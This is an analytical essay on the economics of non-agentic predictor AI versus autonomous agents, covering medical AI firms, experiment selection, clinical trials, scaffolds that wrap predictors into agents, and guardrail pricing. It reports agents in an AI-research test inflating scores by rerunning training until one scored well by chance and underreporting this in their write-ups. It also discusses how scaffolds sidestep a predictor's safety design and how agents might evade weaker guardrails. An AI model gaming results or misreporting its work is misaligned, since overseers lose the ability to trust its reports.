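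Growth has since accelerated. Revenue was $189.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Quartr's *Heartflow Q3 2026 earnings summary*. *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Wallace, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $72.9 million from 98,155 cases, or about $743 per case. That is almost a hundred times the $8 that Alexander paid for an AI forecast. Cases rose 89.5% in a year and revenue 57%, so revenue per case fell about 17%, presumably because more customers bought the newer plaque analysis at a lower price. Heartflow expects revenue of $262 million to $264 million for the year, but doesn't expect to generate cash until 2028.

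### Would a general predictor sell as well?

Each of these models does a narrow task for which there is a lot of data. People can eventually check the results, and someone was already in a position to act on them. The table compares the models on data, checking and payment.

| Model | Training data | How errors come to light | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 170,000 measured structures | Laboratory measurement | DeepMind and a public institute |
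| GraphCast | 39 years of global weather | The weather, within days | DeepMind; public agencies for later versions |
| Transpara | Past mammograms | Biopsies, or a later diagnosis | Screening programs |
| Heartflow | Over 160 million annotated images | Pressure measurements in the artery | Hospitals and insurers |

These models support the claim that prediction can be very valuable without agency, but they also show how little of that value may reach the developer. Researchers paid nothing for AlphaFold's predictions, farmers paid nothing for the weather models' forecasts, and the hospitals that act on Heartflow's analyses keep part of the benefit. Isomorphic may eventually earn much more, but only by going beyond prediction and owning drugs.

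A general predictor would often lack the conditions that helped these models succeed. Suppose the appliance distributor asks whether to open a second warehouse. The predictor would not have thousands of comparable warehouses to learn from, its answer may take five years to check, and the firm will never learn what the other choice would have led to. The prediction could still be good, but the firm would have a much harder time confirming that.

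A narrow product also faces easier regulation. The FDA clears a device for a particular use, and a major change in that use requires a new clearance. A company selling one predictor for hearts, lungs and skin would probably have to provide evidence for each, then persuade insurers to pay for each. A general model might spread development costs over many uses, but the company would still have to run the trials.

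Scientist AI would also compete with the specialized models, which can take little computing power to train. DeepMind trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 chips. A hospital that already uses Transpara would have little reason to switch unless a general predictor found more cancers or explained its findings well enough to change a doctor's decision. Scientist AI could have an advantage in explanation, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining why it folds that way.

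A general predictor may have its strongest commercial case in questions too rare for anyone to build a specialized model. But sellers would have to find many customers with such questions, or a few very rich ones. It would take about 140 companies with Heartflow's expected 2026 revenue to match even the low estimate of $37 billion a year for Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents.

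## Whether scientific and medical progress needs autonomous AI

AlphaFold and the mammography software each do one job in a longer process that people carry out. Bengio and colleagues make a broader claim for Scientist AI, arguing that agentic AI "may not be needed for scientific research" even when the research involves experiments, because people can run the experiments that Scientist AI proposes.

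For a new drug, the work might divide like this:

| Stage | What a predictor can supply | What someone else must do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The odds that a project succeeds | Decide whether success is worth the money |
| Hypothesis | Possible explanations, with probabilities | Choose which to pursue |
| Choice of experiment | How much each option is likely to reveal | Approve one |
| Execution | Warnings of what may go wrong | Mix, measure and repair equipment |
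| Analysis | Revised probabilities | Supply all the results, including failed runs |
| Trial | The odds that the drug works, and likely side effects | Recruit, treat and follow patients |
| Approval | The odds that benefits exceed harms | Make the decision and answer for it |

People already do everything in the right-hand column. The claim therefore depends on how good the predictions are and on how much time and money it takes to have people do the rest.

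### Questions and hypotheses

A predictor could judge which research idea is better, but current models aren't very good at it. In a test called TASTE, Anthropic shows a model two research proposals and asks for the probability that each one wins. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

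*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what researchers in four areas of computing went on to publish. The AI systems found the general directions that a field was working on, but were much worse at turning them into specific approaches. Both tests reward agreement with other researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else liked would score badly. The AI systems were agents, so autonomy doesn't seem to fix their weakness at developing specific approaches.

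Even a perfect predictor would leave part of the first stage to people. It might put a malaria drug's chance of success at 20% and a baldness drug's at 60%, but someone would still have to decide which drug is the better use of the money.

### Choosing an experiment by information gain

A good experiment is one whose result is likely to remove a lot of uncertainty. If each possible explanation has a probability p, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

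H = −Σ p log₂ p

The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the result:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of eight compounds blocks an enzyme, and all eight are equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An assay (a laboratory test) on a mixture of four compounds leaves four candidates whether it is positive or negative. That is 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. An assay on a single compound has a 1 in 8 chance of settling the matter and otherwise leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits:

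3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

Halving the group each time finds the compound in three assays. Testing one compound at a time takes 4.4 on average:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 ≈ 4.4

The seven appears twice because seven negative results also identify the eighth compound.

If the assay on the mixture gives the wrong result 10% of the time, its information gain falls to 0.53 bits, slightly less than that of a perfect assay on one compound. The formula does not account for what an experiment costs or whether anyone needs the answer, so a sensible laboratory would not rely on it alone.

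A predictor can recommend each assay and a person can run it, but the laboratory waits longer for results. If three assays run one after another and each takes six hours, a robot that starts the next one immediately finishes all three in 18 hours. A chemist who starts one each morning at nine gets the third result 54 hours after starting the first. But if each assay takes two weeks, a day's wait between assays adds only two days to six weeks.

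Sometimes the chemist doesn't have to wait for one result before starting the next assay. If the compounds are numbered from 1 to 8, the predictor could recommend three mixtures at the start: compounds 5 to 8, compounds 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the even-numbered compounds. Each compound produces a different pattern of results, so the chemist can run all three assays at once and have the answer in six hours. This works because the choice of mixtures doesn't depend on earlier results, whereas in real research the choice of the next experiment often does.

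Real research also offers too many possible experiments to score individually. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator that proposes an experiment more often the more information it is likely to yield. To estimate the gain, the system picks an experiment, picks a theory in proportion to its probability, and simulates a result as if that theory were true. It then calculates:

log₂ [P(result | theory, experiment) / P(result | experiment)]

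The information gain is the average over many such simulations. If compound 3 is the right one, a mixture containing it will certainly test positive. The probability of a positive test across all eight theories is one half, so this simulation gives log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. This training does not require a laboratory. But according to the paper, the search for information could also favor tampering with the source of the data, so its designers would have to rule out such experiments.

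### Do systems that act also learn better?

Besides the economic argument against tools, Gwern argues that systems that can act will also become better at prediction, so an agent would outperform a tool even at answering questions. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to know when acting is useless, it should do at least as well.

Much of the advantage comes from choosing which data to collect. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 100 mg, and researchers want to find that dose to within 1 mg. Testing random doses would take about 100 tests, while testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would take seven. To get within 0.1 mg, random testing would take about 1,000 tests and halving the range would take ten. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human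 games, which made it as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that never appeared in those games.

However, choosing data and collecting it are separate jobs. A predictor that recommends testing 50 mg, then 25 or 75 mg depending on the result, also needs seven tests. Many of Gwern's other examples, such as a neural network that spends longer on difficult inputs, take place inside the computer and don't require the AI to act in the world.

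The reply is weaker when learning takes a huge number of quick steps. Nobody could have relayed AlphaGo's moves over millions of games, although ordinary software could run the games without affecting anything outside the computer. The reply is harder to defend when a system is learning to control a robot arm. Gwern notes that a large collection of random arm movements might not include a single successful grip, so the system has to try something, see what happens and adjust. Having a person approve every movement would make this impractically slow.

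Experiments also make it harder to distinguish a predictor from an agent. Bengio and colleagues say that one could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next question. A research cycle does something similar, except that a person decides which experiments to run, and that difference is small if the person approves every suggestion without reading it.

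### Experiments on AI models

AI research offers the best test of whether the system that chooses experiments also needs to run them. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, but a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks, such as training a language model, gets 40 hours of computing time on one chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to instruct the same coding agent.

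The main result compares the computing time that a model and the best expert attempt need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about nine hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

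Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a smaller comparison that is more useful for the claim about autonomy, in which Opus 4.8 did the whole job, including the programming. Its efficiency relative to the experts was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it had to describe each experiment to a second copy of itself. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are too noisy to rule out a fairly large one. Separating the jobs nearly doubled the cost, from $101 to $190 per attempt.

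This is encouraging for predictors, but both parts of the system were agents. The model choosing the experiments worked for up to 120 hours without anyone approving its choices, and a person doing the coding agent's work would have been much slower.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by giving models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results, and asking what score each would get. Guessing that the score will equal the previous one gives an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models' errors are roughly halfway between these two figures. Better predictions would save money because a laboratory can skip an experiment if it already knows the result.

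Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. A well-calibrated predictor should be better at judging results, because its main function is to estimate uncertainty.

The tasks also have a quick, clear score, which most research lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did the experts' solutions, so the tasks may not require one.

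Agents have struggled when a task requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to train a model. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent method developed by human researchers in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen it. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for its slower training. Fable 5's method didn't help.

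Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned the repeated runs. A person would therefore have to check everything the agents reported.

Newer models that probably knew about SDPO from their training data still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. The study covers only one method, but its result counts against both sides. Autonomy alone did not produce the discovery, and a predictor that only described SDPO would have left a lot of difficult work to someone else.

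An agent can already carry out the whole research process, but at a lower standard. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions.

### Mathematical proofs

AI's most impressive discoveries of late 2026 are in mathematics, which requires no physical experiments. The amount of human involvement varied. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that a Claude model found the core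 of a faster method for a central logic problem with no human input. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a model also found the argument for a result on the invariant subspace problem, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

A probability would have been a poor substitute for these proofs. Most mathematicians already believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so they would have learned almost nothing from a predictor that put it at 99%. But a proof is a kind of explanation, and a predictor could in principle supply one.

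A proof is hard to find without a long unsupervised search. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because Lean does the checking, nobody has to approve each line, which at ten seconds a line would take one person about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. But a system that proposes steps, reads the errors and tries again for days has a lot of autonomy, even if it can't affect anything outside the computer. Mathematics is therefore a strong case for autonomy, but it is a weak guide to sciences in which an experiment takes a month.

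### Diagnosing a patient step by step

Medical diagnosis is closer to the example of the eight compounds, because a doctor chooses each test based on the last result. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works this way. Several AI "doctors" propose and debate diagnoses, then the system asks a question, orders a test or settles on an answer. Park (박, 2026) explains in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system weighs the expected value of each test against its price.

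On 304 very difficult published cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft estimates that the tests MAI-DxO ordered cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the physicians were at a disadvantage on the difficult cases, because specialists or whole teams would normally handle them. The cases were also simulated, and according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the benchmark did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients at a Boston hospital.

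If the results hold up in hospitals, a hospital should be able to get most of the benefit by buying AI that only makes recommendations and leaving every order to its staff. A nurse has to draw the blood either way. If a result takes an hour to come back and a doctor takes one minute to approve the test, the approval adds less than 2% to the wait.

### A robot in the laboratory

Automated laboratories both choose experiments and run them. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool describe a robot that searched for a better mixture to produce hydrogen from water using light. Over eight days, the robot ran 688 experiments across ten variables, such as the amount of each ingredient, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with.

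A fairly simple statistical program chose the mixtures in batches. At 16 samples per batch, 688 experiments make 43 batches, or one every four and a half hours. If a chemist had approved three batches a day, including one to run overnight, the work would have taken 15 days instead of eight. If the chemist had also done the experiments by hand, at ten a day, it would have taken 69 working days. In this example, automating the lab work saves much more time than letting the program choose batches without approval. A laboratory could keep the robot, use a predictor to recommend each batch and have a person approve it.

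Automating experiments can also make analysis the bottleneck. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in California, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They partly blamed the automated analysis, which had misread some X-ray measurements.

### Why clinical trials would still take years

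A promising drug then has to be tested on people, and this takes far longer than most laboratory work. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the American trade group BIO and two data firms, gives these averages for successful drugs:

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years |
| Phase II, first evidence that it works | 3.6 years |
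| Phase III, large trials | 3.3 years |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years |
| Total | 10.5 years |

Suppose finding the drug and testing it in animals takes another five years. If a predictor cut this to two years and an agent cut it to one, the totals would be 12.5 and 11.5 years. The laboratory work would take half as long with the agent as with the predictor, but patients would get the drug only 8% sooner. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the trials take the same time in both cases.

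Some of the delay is unavoidable. If researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years, they have to wait three years. An AI might find an early sign in the blood that predicts heart attacks, but regulators wouldn't accept it until long trials showed that it was reliable.

An agent could speed up other parts of a trial by searching medical records for suitable patients, contacting hospitals and preparing the paperwork. A predictor could only suggest whom to ask, but it could also help decide when to stop the trial. Gwern notes that trials that check results as they arrive can often finish with a fraction of the patients, and a safety committee can use a predicted probability and still make the decision itself.

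Predictions may help medicine most by keeping bad drugs out of trials. The BIO report found that 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I eventually won approval, or about one in 13. If better predictions doubled that rate, companies would need to test only about six drugs for each approval. They would run far fewer trials of drugs that fail, though each trial would take just as long. None of this requires an autonomous agent.

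### Feasibility, speed and cost

Proponents of AI that only answers questions are mostly right that science and medicine can progress without autonomous agents. People can carry out every stage of drug research if they can use an AI's predictions to decide what to try. The exceptions are tasks with so many steps that nobody could approve each one, such as writing a very long proof or learning to control a robot. This assumes that someone can build a Scientist AI whose predictions are as good as those of the best agents, which nobody has yet shown.

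Speed depends on how long the experiment takes. Suppose each result waits an average of 12 hours before a person reads it and starts the next experiment:

| Experiment | Time without the wait | Time with it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | 5 minutes | 12 hours 5 minutes | 145 times |
| Overnight assay | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2 times |
| Cell culture | 2 weeks | 14.5 days | 1.04 times |
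| Animal study | 6 months | 6 months and 12 hours | 1.003 times |

Running experiments in batches reduces the slowdown from giving up autonomy, but the slowdown could still be large in software and AI research, where agents already sell best. In biology and medicine, it is fairly small.

An attempt at a *TasteVal* task cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, whose time the researchers valued at $119 an hour. If a person had to spend ten hours passing on the model's instructions at the same rate, the AI attempt would cost $1,472, still less than a sixth of the expert's cost. But the seller of an agent could charge up to $1,190 for removing that extra work, more than four times the cost of the original attempt. In a drug trial that costs tens of millions of dollars, the same ten hours would hardly matter to the buyer.

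## How customers turn a question-answering system into an agent

Customers can turn a predictor into an agent themselves, using ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold sends questions to the predictor, carries out the action that scores best, and repeats the process. If this works well, the predictor's seller could earn money from agents without training one.

### The loop

Suppose the appliance distributor wants a late shipment to reach its warehouse by Friday. Its scaffold could work like this:

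1. Describe the situation, including where the container is, which ships have space and how much the firm may spend.
2. List possible next actions, such as booking another ship.
3. Ask the predictor how likely the shipment is to arrive by Friday after each action.
4. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
5. Add the result to the description and repeat until the job is done or the money runs out.

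Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* similarly describes an agent's work as a cycle of planning, acting, observing and adjusting. Its definition requires the model to direct this cycle. Here a fixed script directs it instead, though the distributor would hardly notice the difference.

The system's goal comes from the customer's question and the rule for choosing among the answers, so the predictor doesn't need to prefer any arrival date. If the firm changed step 4 to pick the lowest probability, the predictor would give the same answers, but the system would delay the shipment instead.

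Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one ingredient of dangerous agency prevents most of the danger. The scaffold restores the means to act and the goal, the two ingredients that Scientist AI limits or leaves out. It also adds a memory, because Scientist AI keeps no record of earlier questions. The paper also describes a simpler version, in which the software asks what an agent with a certain goal would do next and then does it. This version needs one answer per step, but it imitates an agent instead of comparing the options.

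An old online post, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a tool's best plan for almost any goal would be to turn itself into an agent with that goal. Some commenters objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not do this. But a predictor could recommend this plan without having goals of its own. If the distributor's list of actions includes giving the software control of every booking, and that would get more shipments delivered on time, an accurate predictor will rate it highly.

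### What 200 queries buy

The scaffold sends one query for each of five candidate actions at each of 40 steps, or 200 queries per task. At an assumed one cent per query, a task costs $2, compared with one cent for a manager who asks a single question.

One cent is a plausible price, but the actual price could be very different because each query has to include the record of all previous steps. If every step adds 500 tokens to the record, the 200 queries together contain about 2 million tokens. At Anthropic's September 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.1, reading them would cost about $20 at the full rate, or $0.50 at the rate for text the model has recently processed.

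Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability r, and one error ruins the task, the share of tasks that finish without error is r^n for n steps:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |

The distributor's clerk can rebook a shipment for $8. If the clerk redoes every failed task, the average cost with the scaffold at 99% reliability is:

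$2 + 0.33 × $8 ≈ $4.64

At 95% reliability the cost is about $8.96, so the firm would do better to leave the work to the clerk. The scaffold saves money only if each step is at least 96.6% reliable, and that figure excludes the cost of noticing failures and paying for mistaken bookings.

The table understates the success rate of a system that can detect and correct its own errors. If the 95% system caught and corrected nine out of ten errors, it would finish 82% of 40-step tasks. Calibrated probabilities could help detect these errors. If even the best action has only a 30% chance of success, something has probably gone wrong, and the scaffold can stop and call the manager.

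If each answer takes ten seconds and the five queries at each step run in parallel, the predictions add less than seven minutes to a task. That delay is acceptable for a freight shipment but would make the system useless for high-frequency trading. Comparing every sequence of three actions would take 125 queries per step instead of five and raise the cost from $2 to $50.

The predictor also has to assume what the firm will do after the first action. Whether a shipment arrives by Friday depends on what the firm does on Wednesday and Thursday. The most accurate assumption would be that the firm keeps following the predictor's advice. This conflicts with one of Scientist AI's proposed safety measures, which is to make each prediction as if nobody will see it.

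The results of actions that nobody has tried are even harder to predict. The distributor might think of swapping containers with a competitor, but no shipping records show how that usually turns out. A good predictor would report great uncertainty, but a worse one might overestimate the chance of success. A rule that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick overestimates.

Suppose each of the five actions has a true 60% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the five estimates will average about 72%, even though the predictor isn't biased towards any action. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in 2006 and showed that proper Bayesian estimates correct for it. Scientist AI is meant to produce such estimates, but its neural network can only approximate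 them, and the approximation is likely to be worst for unfamiliar actions.

### From ReAct to models trained on tasks

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google built ReAct, the first widely copied loop of this kind, around PaLM, a Google model trained only to predict text. They gave PaLM a few worked examples, each showing written thoughts, the actions that followed and their results. PaLM continued the pattern, while ordinary software carried out each action and added the result to the text. In a text game about household chores, the best version of ReAct completed 71% of tasks, compared with 37% for a system trained on many thousands of demonstrations.

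Auto-GPT made the idea famous in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the software repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the next command, ran it and saved the result. It often got stuck repeating itself. Han Xiao, who ran the AI company Jina AI, calculated that a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40. (GPT-4 was no longer a pure predictor, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, but it had little or no training in running long tasks.)

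Developers then trained the models for this work. In June 2023 OpenAI released models trained to write requests to other software in a fixed format. Developers later trained models on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug, by rewarding successful attempts.

Tests on real software bugs help separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the training. The 2024 SWE-agent paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when it saw some relevant files and answered once, and 12.5% when the SWE-agent scaffold let it search the program, edit it and run tests. DeepSWE is a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that was trained in 2025 on 4,500 programming tasks. The training raised the model's success rate on an easier set of bugs from 23% to 42%.

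Both the scaffold and the training appear to matter, although these percentages are far below what today's agents achieve. At a 23% success rate, a customer needs an average of 4.3 attempts to fix a bug, compared with 2.4 at 42%. To compete, the seller of the untrained version could charge only a little over half the trained version's price per attempt, or less if failed attempts take time to check.

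The 2026 version of Scientist AI rules out training a model on the outcomes of its own attempts. A predictor could still learn from a fixed collection of other agents' attempts, including which actions led to success, and that might recover much of the ability lost without such training. But the records would cover the situations those agents got into, and the wrapped predictor would make different choices and get into different situations. Someone would also have to build the agents that produce the records.

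### Barak's intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is more optimistic about what prediction alone provides. In a 2023 reply to Gwern's argument that tools will lose to agents, he compared a large text predictor to a forklift for intelligence. Developers use almost all of the computing power (99.9% for models like GPT-3.5, by Barak's figure) to train the model to predict a fixed body of text. He considers this a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. A light "adapter" then makes the predictor useful as a chatbot or an agent.

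That share has since fallen. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that the later training of its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much computation as the initial training on text. Most of the computation still went into prediction.

The amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to commercial value. DeepSWE's training took 64 chips six days, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train Qwen from scratch, yet it nearly doubled the success rate. An adapter can take little computation to make and still be the reason customers pay. Barak doesn't deny this, and accepts that people will build useful agents.

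If Barak is right that the intelligence comes from the predictor, customers could buy a predictor and add their own adapter to turn it into an agent. But a Scientist AI would be harder to adapt than Barak's text predictors, because it reports probabilities and writes out the next command only if someone asks what an agent would do.

### How much API use delegates whole tasks

In September 2025, Anthropic reported in its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, that 77% of business uses of Claude's API involved automation, compared with about half of uses on its chat site. A use counts as automation if the customer hands over a task with little discussion, or hands it over and gives feedback when necessary. Asking for an explanation or working on a draft with Claude counts as augmentation.

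The 77% figure is now out of date. Anthropic (2026) found that automation still dominated API use in November 2025, but Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) says that it "decreased sharply" by February. Neither that report nor the latest edition, from June, gives a percentage in the main text.

The decrease may reflect how API use is recorded rather than a drop in how much businesses delegate. Each API record in the January edition is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. By February, Claude Code supplied a large share of the records. It splits a job into many small calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks. If a programmer delegates an entire bug fix, that job could produce dozens of records, few of which look like delegation. Anthropic mentions the splitting to explain a different statistic, so it is only a possible explanation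 for this decrease.

Automation is also different from autonomy. Anthropic's example is translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. A program that requested a thousand delay probabilities a day might count as automation too, even with no agent involved. The API figures also leave out Anthropic's large sales through cloud providers.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) has better evidence on autonomy. It rated Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. When both ran on Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26. To produce a blog post, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. The software around a model, and the people who choose to use it, therefore seem to affect autonomy a lot. This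 is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an agent by putting software around a predictor, although Sonnet's developers had already trained it to use tools.

Automated trading and market monitoring is a growing use, and it is close to what a wrapped predictor might do well. Its share of API traffic at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, as did the share for sales and outreach. A trading program can already place orders, so much of what it lacks is more accurate probabilities.

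### How application companies share the money

Application companies could write the scaffold, sell the finished agent and pay the predictor's seller for queries, so the seller would not have to find every customer itself. If an application company charged the distributor $4 per rebooking and spent $2 of it on queries, the predictor's seller would receive half the revenue without selling an agent.

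Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, estimates that application companies keep 40% of the gross profit in AI (revenue minus the direct cost of supplying the product). The cloud companies that rent out AI chips get 28%, and those that run the models get 24%. Tunguz leaves out the falling value of the chips and assumes that applications have a gross margin of 40%, or 40 cents of gross profit per dollar of sales.

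Many application companies have kept much less of their revenue. The Chinese outlet LatePost, in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (2026), cites a study by the investment firm Bessemer that found an average gross margin of about 25% among 20 fast-growing AI companies. Mature cloud software companies keep around 70%. Cursor's margin was −23% in the quarter to January 2026, meaning it spent $1.23 on direct costs for each dollar of sales. Including the cost of running models for free users, the margin was about −31%.

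Companies that sell answers can also have low margins. Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a gross margin of about 60% for 2024, but it had classified as research spending roughly $33 million in computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users. If it had counted them as direct costs, its gross margin would have been negative.

Model suppliers may find it hard to keep taking such a large share. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs reduced the margin of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, from about 50% to −50% by June 2026. The margin became positive again after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Cursor had slightly positive margins by April, which Sacra attributes to Cursor using its own model and sending work to cheaper ones.

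Suppliers also compete with the companies that buy from them. According to Amplifying, Cursor reportedly once accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic's launch of Claude Code led Cursor to put more effort into its own models. A company selling a predictor would also be tempted to sell the finished agent itself, and LawZero already plans to build an agent from its predictor.

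A supplier can take a percentage of sales instead of charging for each query. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through its cloud. A revised deal ended these payments, according to Palazzolo and Weinberg in *The Nuances of Cursor’s Gross Margin; Comparing GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos*.

### What the seller can allow

The predictor's seller would earn the most per task by letting customers build agents. The distributor's 40-step rebooking earns it $2, 200 times as much as a single question. The seller's income would also grow with the number of agents customers built. It could still truthfully say that the predictor has no goals, but it could no longer claim that its product keeps powerful agents out of the world.

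Scientist AI's filter for harmful answers would not necessarily stop customers from turning the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues list this among the dangers the filter should guard against, but each question about freight looks harmless on its own. The filter would have to estimate the risk of the customer's whole system, which it may know little about.

A seller could forbid wrapping by contract. Large companies would mostly comply, since they have lawyers and a reputation to lose. Enforcing the ban against smaller customers would be difficult, because a scaffold sends the same questions as a manager comparing ports by hand. The seller would lose the revenue from customers who obeyed the ban and might unknowingly keep some from those who broke it. Bengio and colleagues say that preventing misuse requires laws and treaties as well as technical measures.

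A contract could also allow some agents. The same paper accepts that narrow ones, such as a system that only drives a car or operates a laboratory robot, might be safe enough. The contract could then let the distributor automate bookings of up to $500 but nothing else. The seller would keep part of the revenue and defend the more modest claim that it supplies agents only for limited jobs.

Limiting the number of queries is easier to enforce. With a cap of 100 a day, a manager could work normally, but a 200-query task would take two days. The cap would also block good customers who don't use agents, such as a lender that needs thousands of credit predictions a day.

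Delaying each answer would be better targeted. If every answer took ten minutes, a lender could still send all its questions at once and wait ten minutes, but a 40-step task would take at least 6 hours and 40 minutes because each step depends on the last. The distributor might accept that for a shipment, but a programmer would probably choose a faster agent, so the seller would lose much of the coding market, currently the largest for agents. A delay also wouldn't stop a customer from running a thousand slow tasks at once. None of these limits would work for a predictor that customers can download and run themselves.

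The seller could instead offer the predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, as Bengio and colleagues propose. This fits the claim that the predictor is non-agentic much better, because it would only help stop actions, not choose them. The seller's income would still depend on other companies building agents, so a ban on agents would end it.

Such checks already exist. Cursor's *Auto review* describes a classifier that decides whether to allow an agent's actions. Cursor found that only a small share of actions need it, because the software has already approved many commands or runs them where they can't do damage. When the classifier allowed the same case six times out of ten and blocked it in the rest, Cursor usually took this as a sign that the classifier's instructions were unclear. A predictor that gave a stable probability could make such borderline cases easier to handle.

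Few actions need review, which limits what a seller of reviews can earn. Suppose one action in ten needs a review, and each review costs one cent. A 40-step task would then bring in four cents, or 2% of the $2 that the agent's own model calls would cost. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, estimated earlier at $37 billion to $59 billion a year, 2% is about $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion, less than FICO earns from credit scores.

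The price per check may have to be higher. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could get around it. If that made each check cost five cents, as much as one of the agent's own calls, revenue from checks would be 10% of what the agents earn, or $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion.

A good check could be worth far more than four cents to a customer. If one action in 10,000 would cost the distributor $500, the expected loss is $2 per task, and a check that prevented half of that loss would be worth $1. But Cursor built its own classifier, and Meta gives away Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe requests and replies. A seller of predictors would have to show that its checks catch expensive mistakes that these tools miss. The seller might have an advantage with insurers and regulators, who may not want an agent's maker to be the only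 one checking it.

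## What an economy limited to AI tools would forgo

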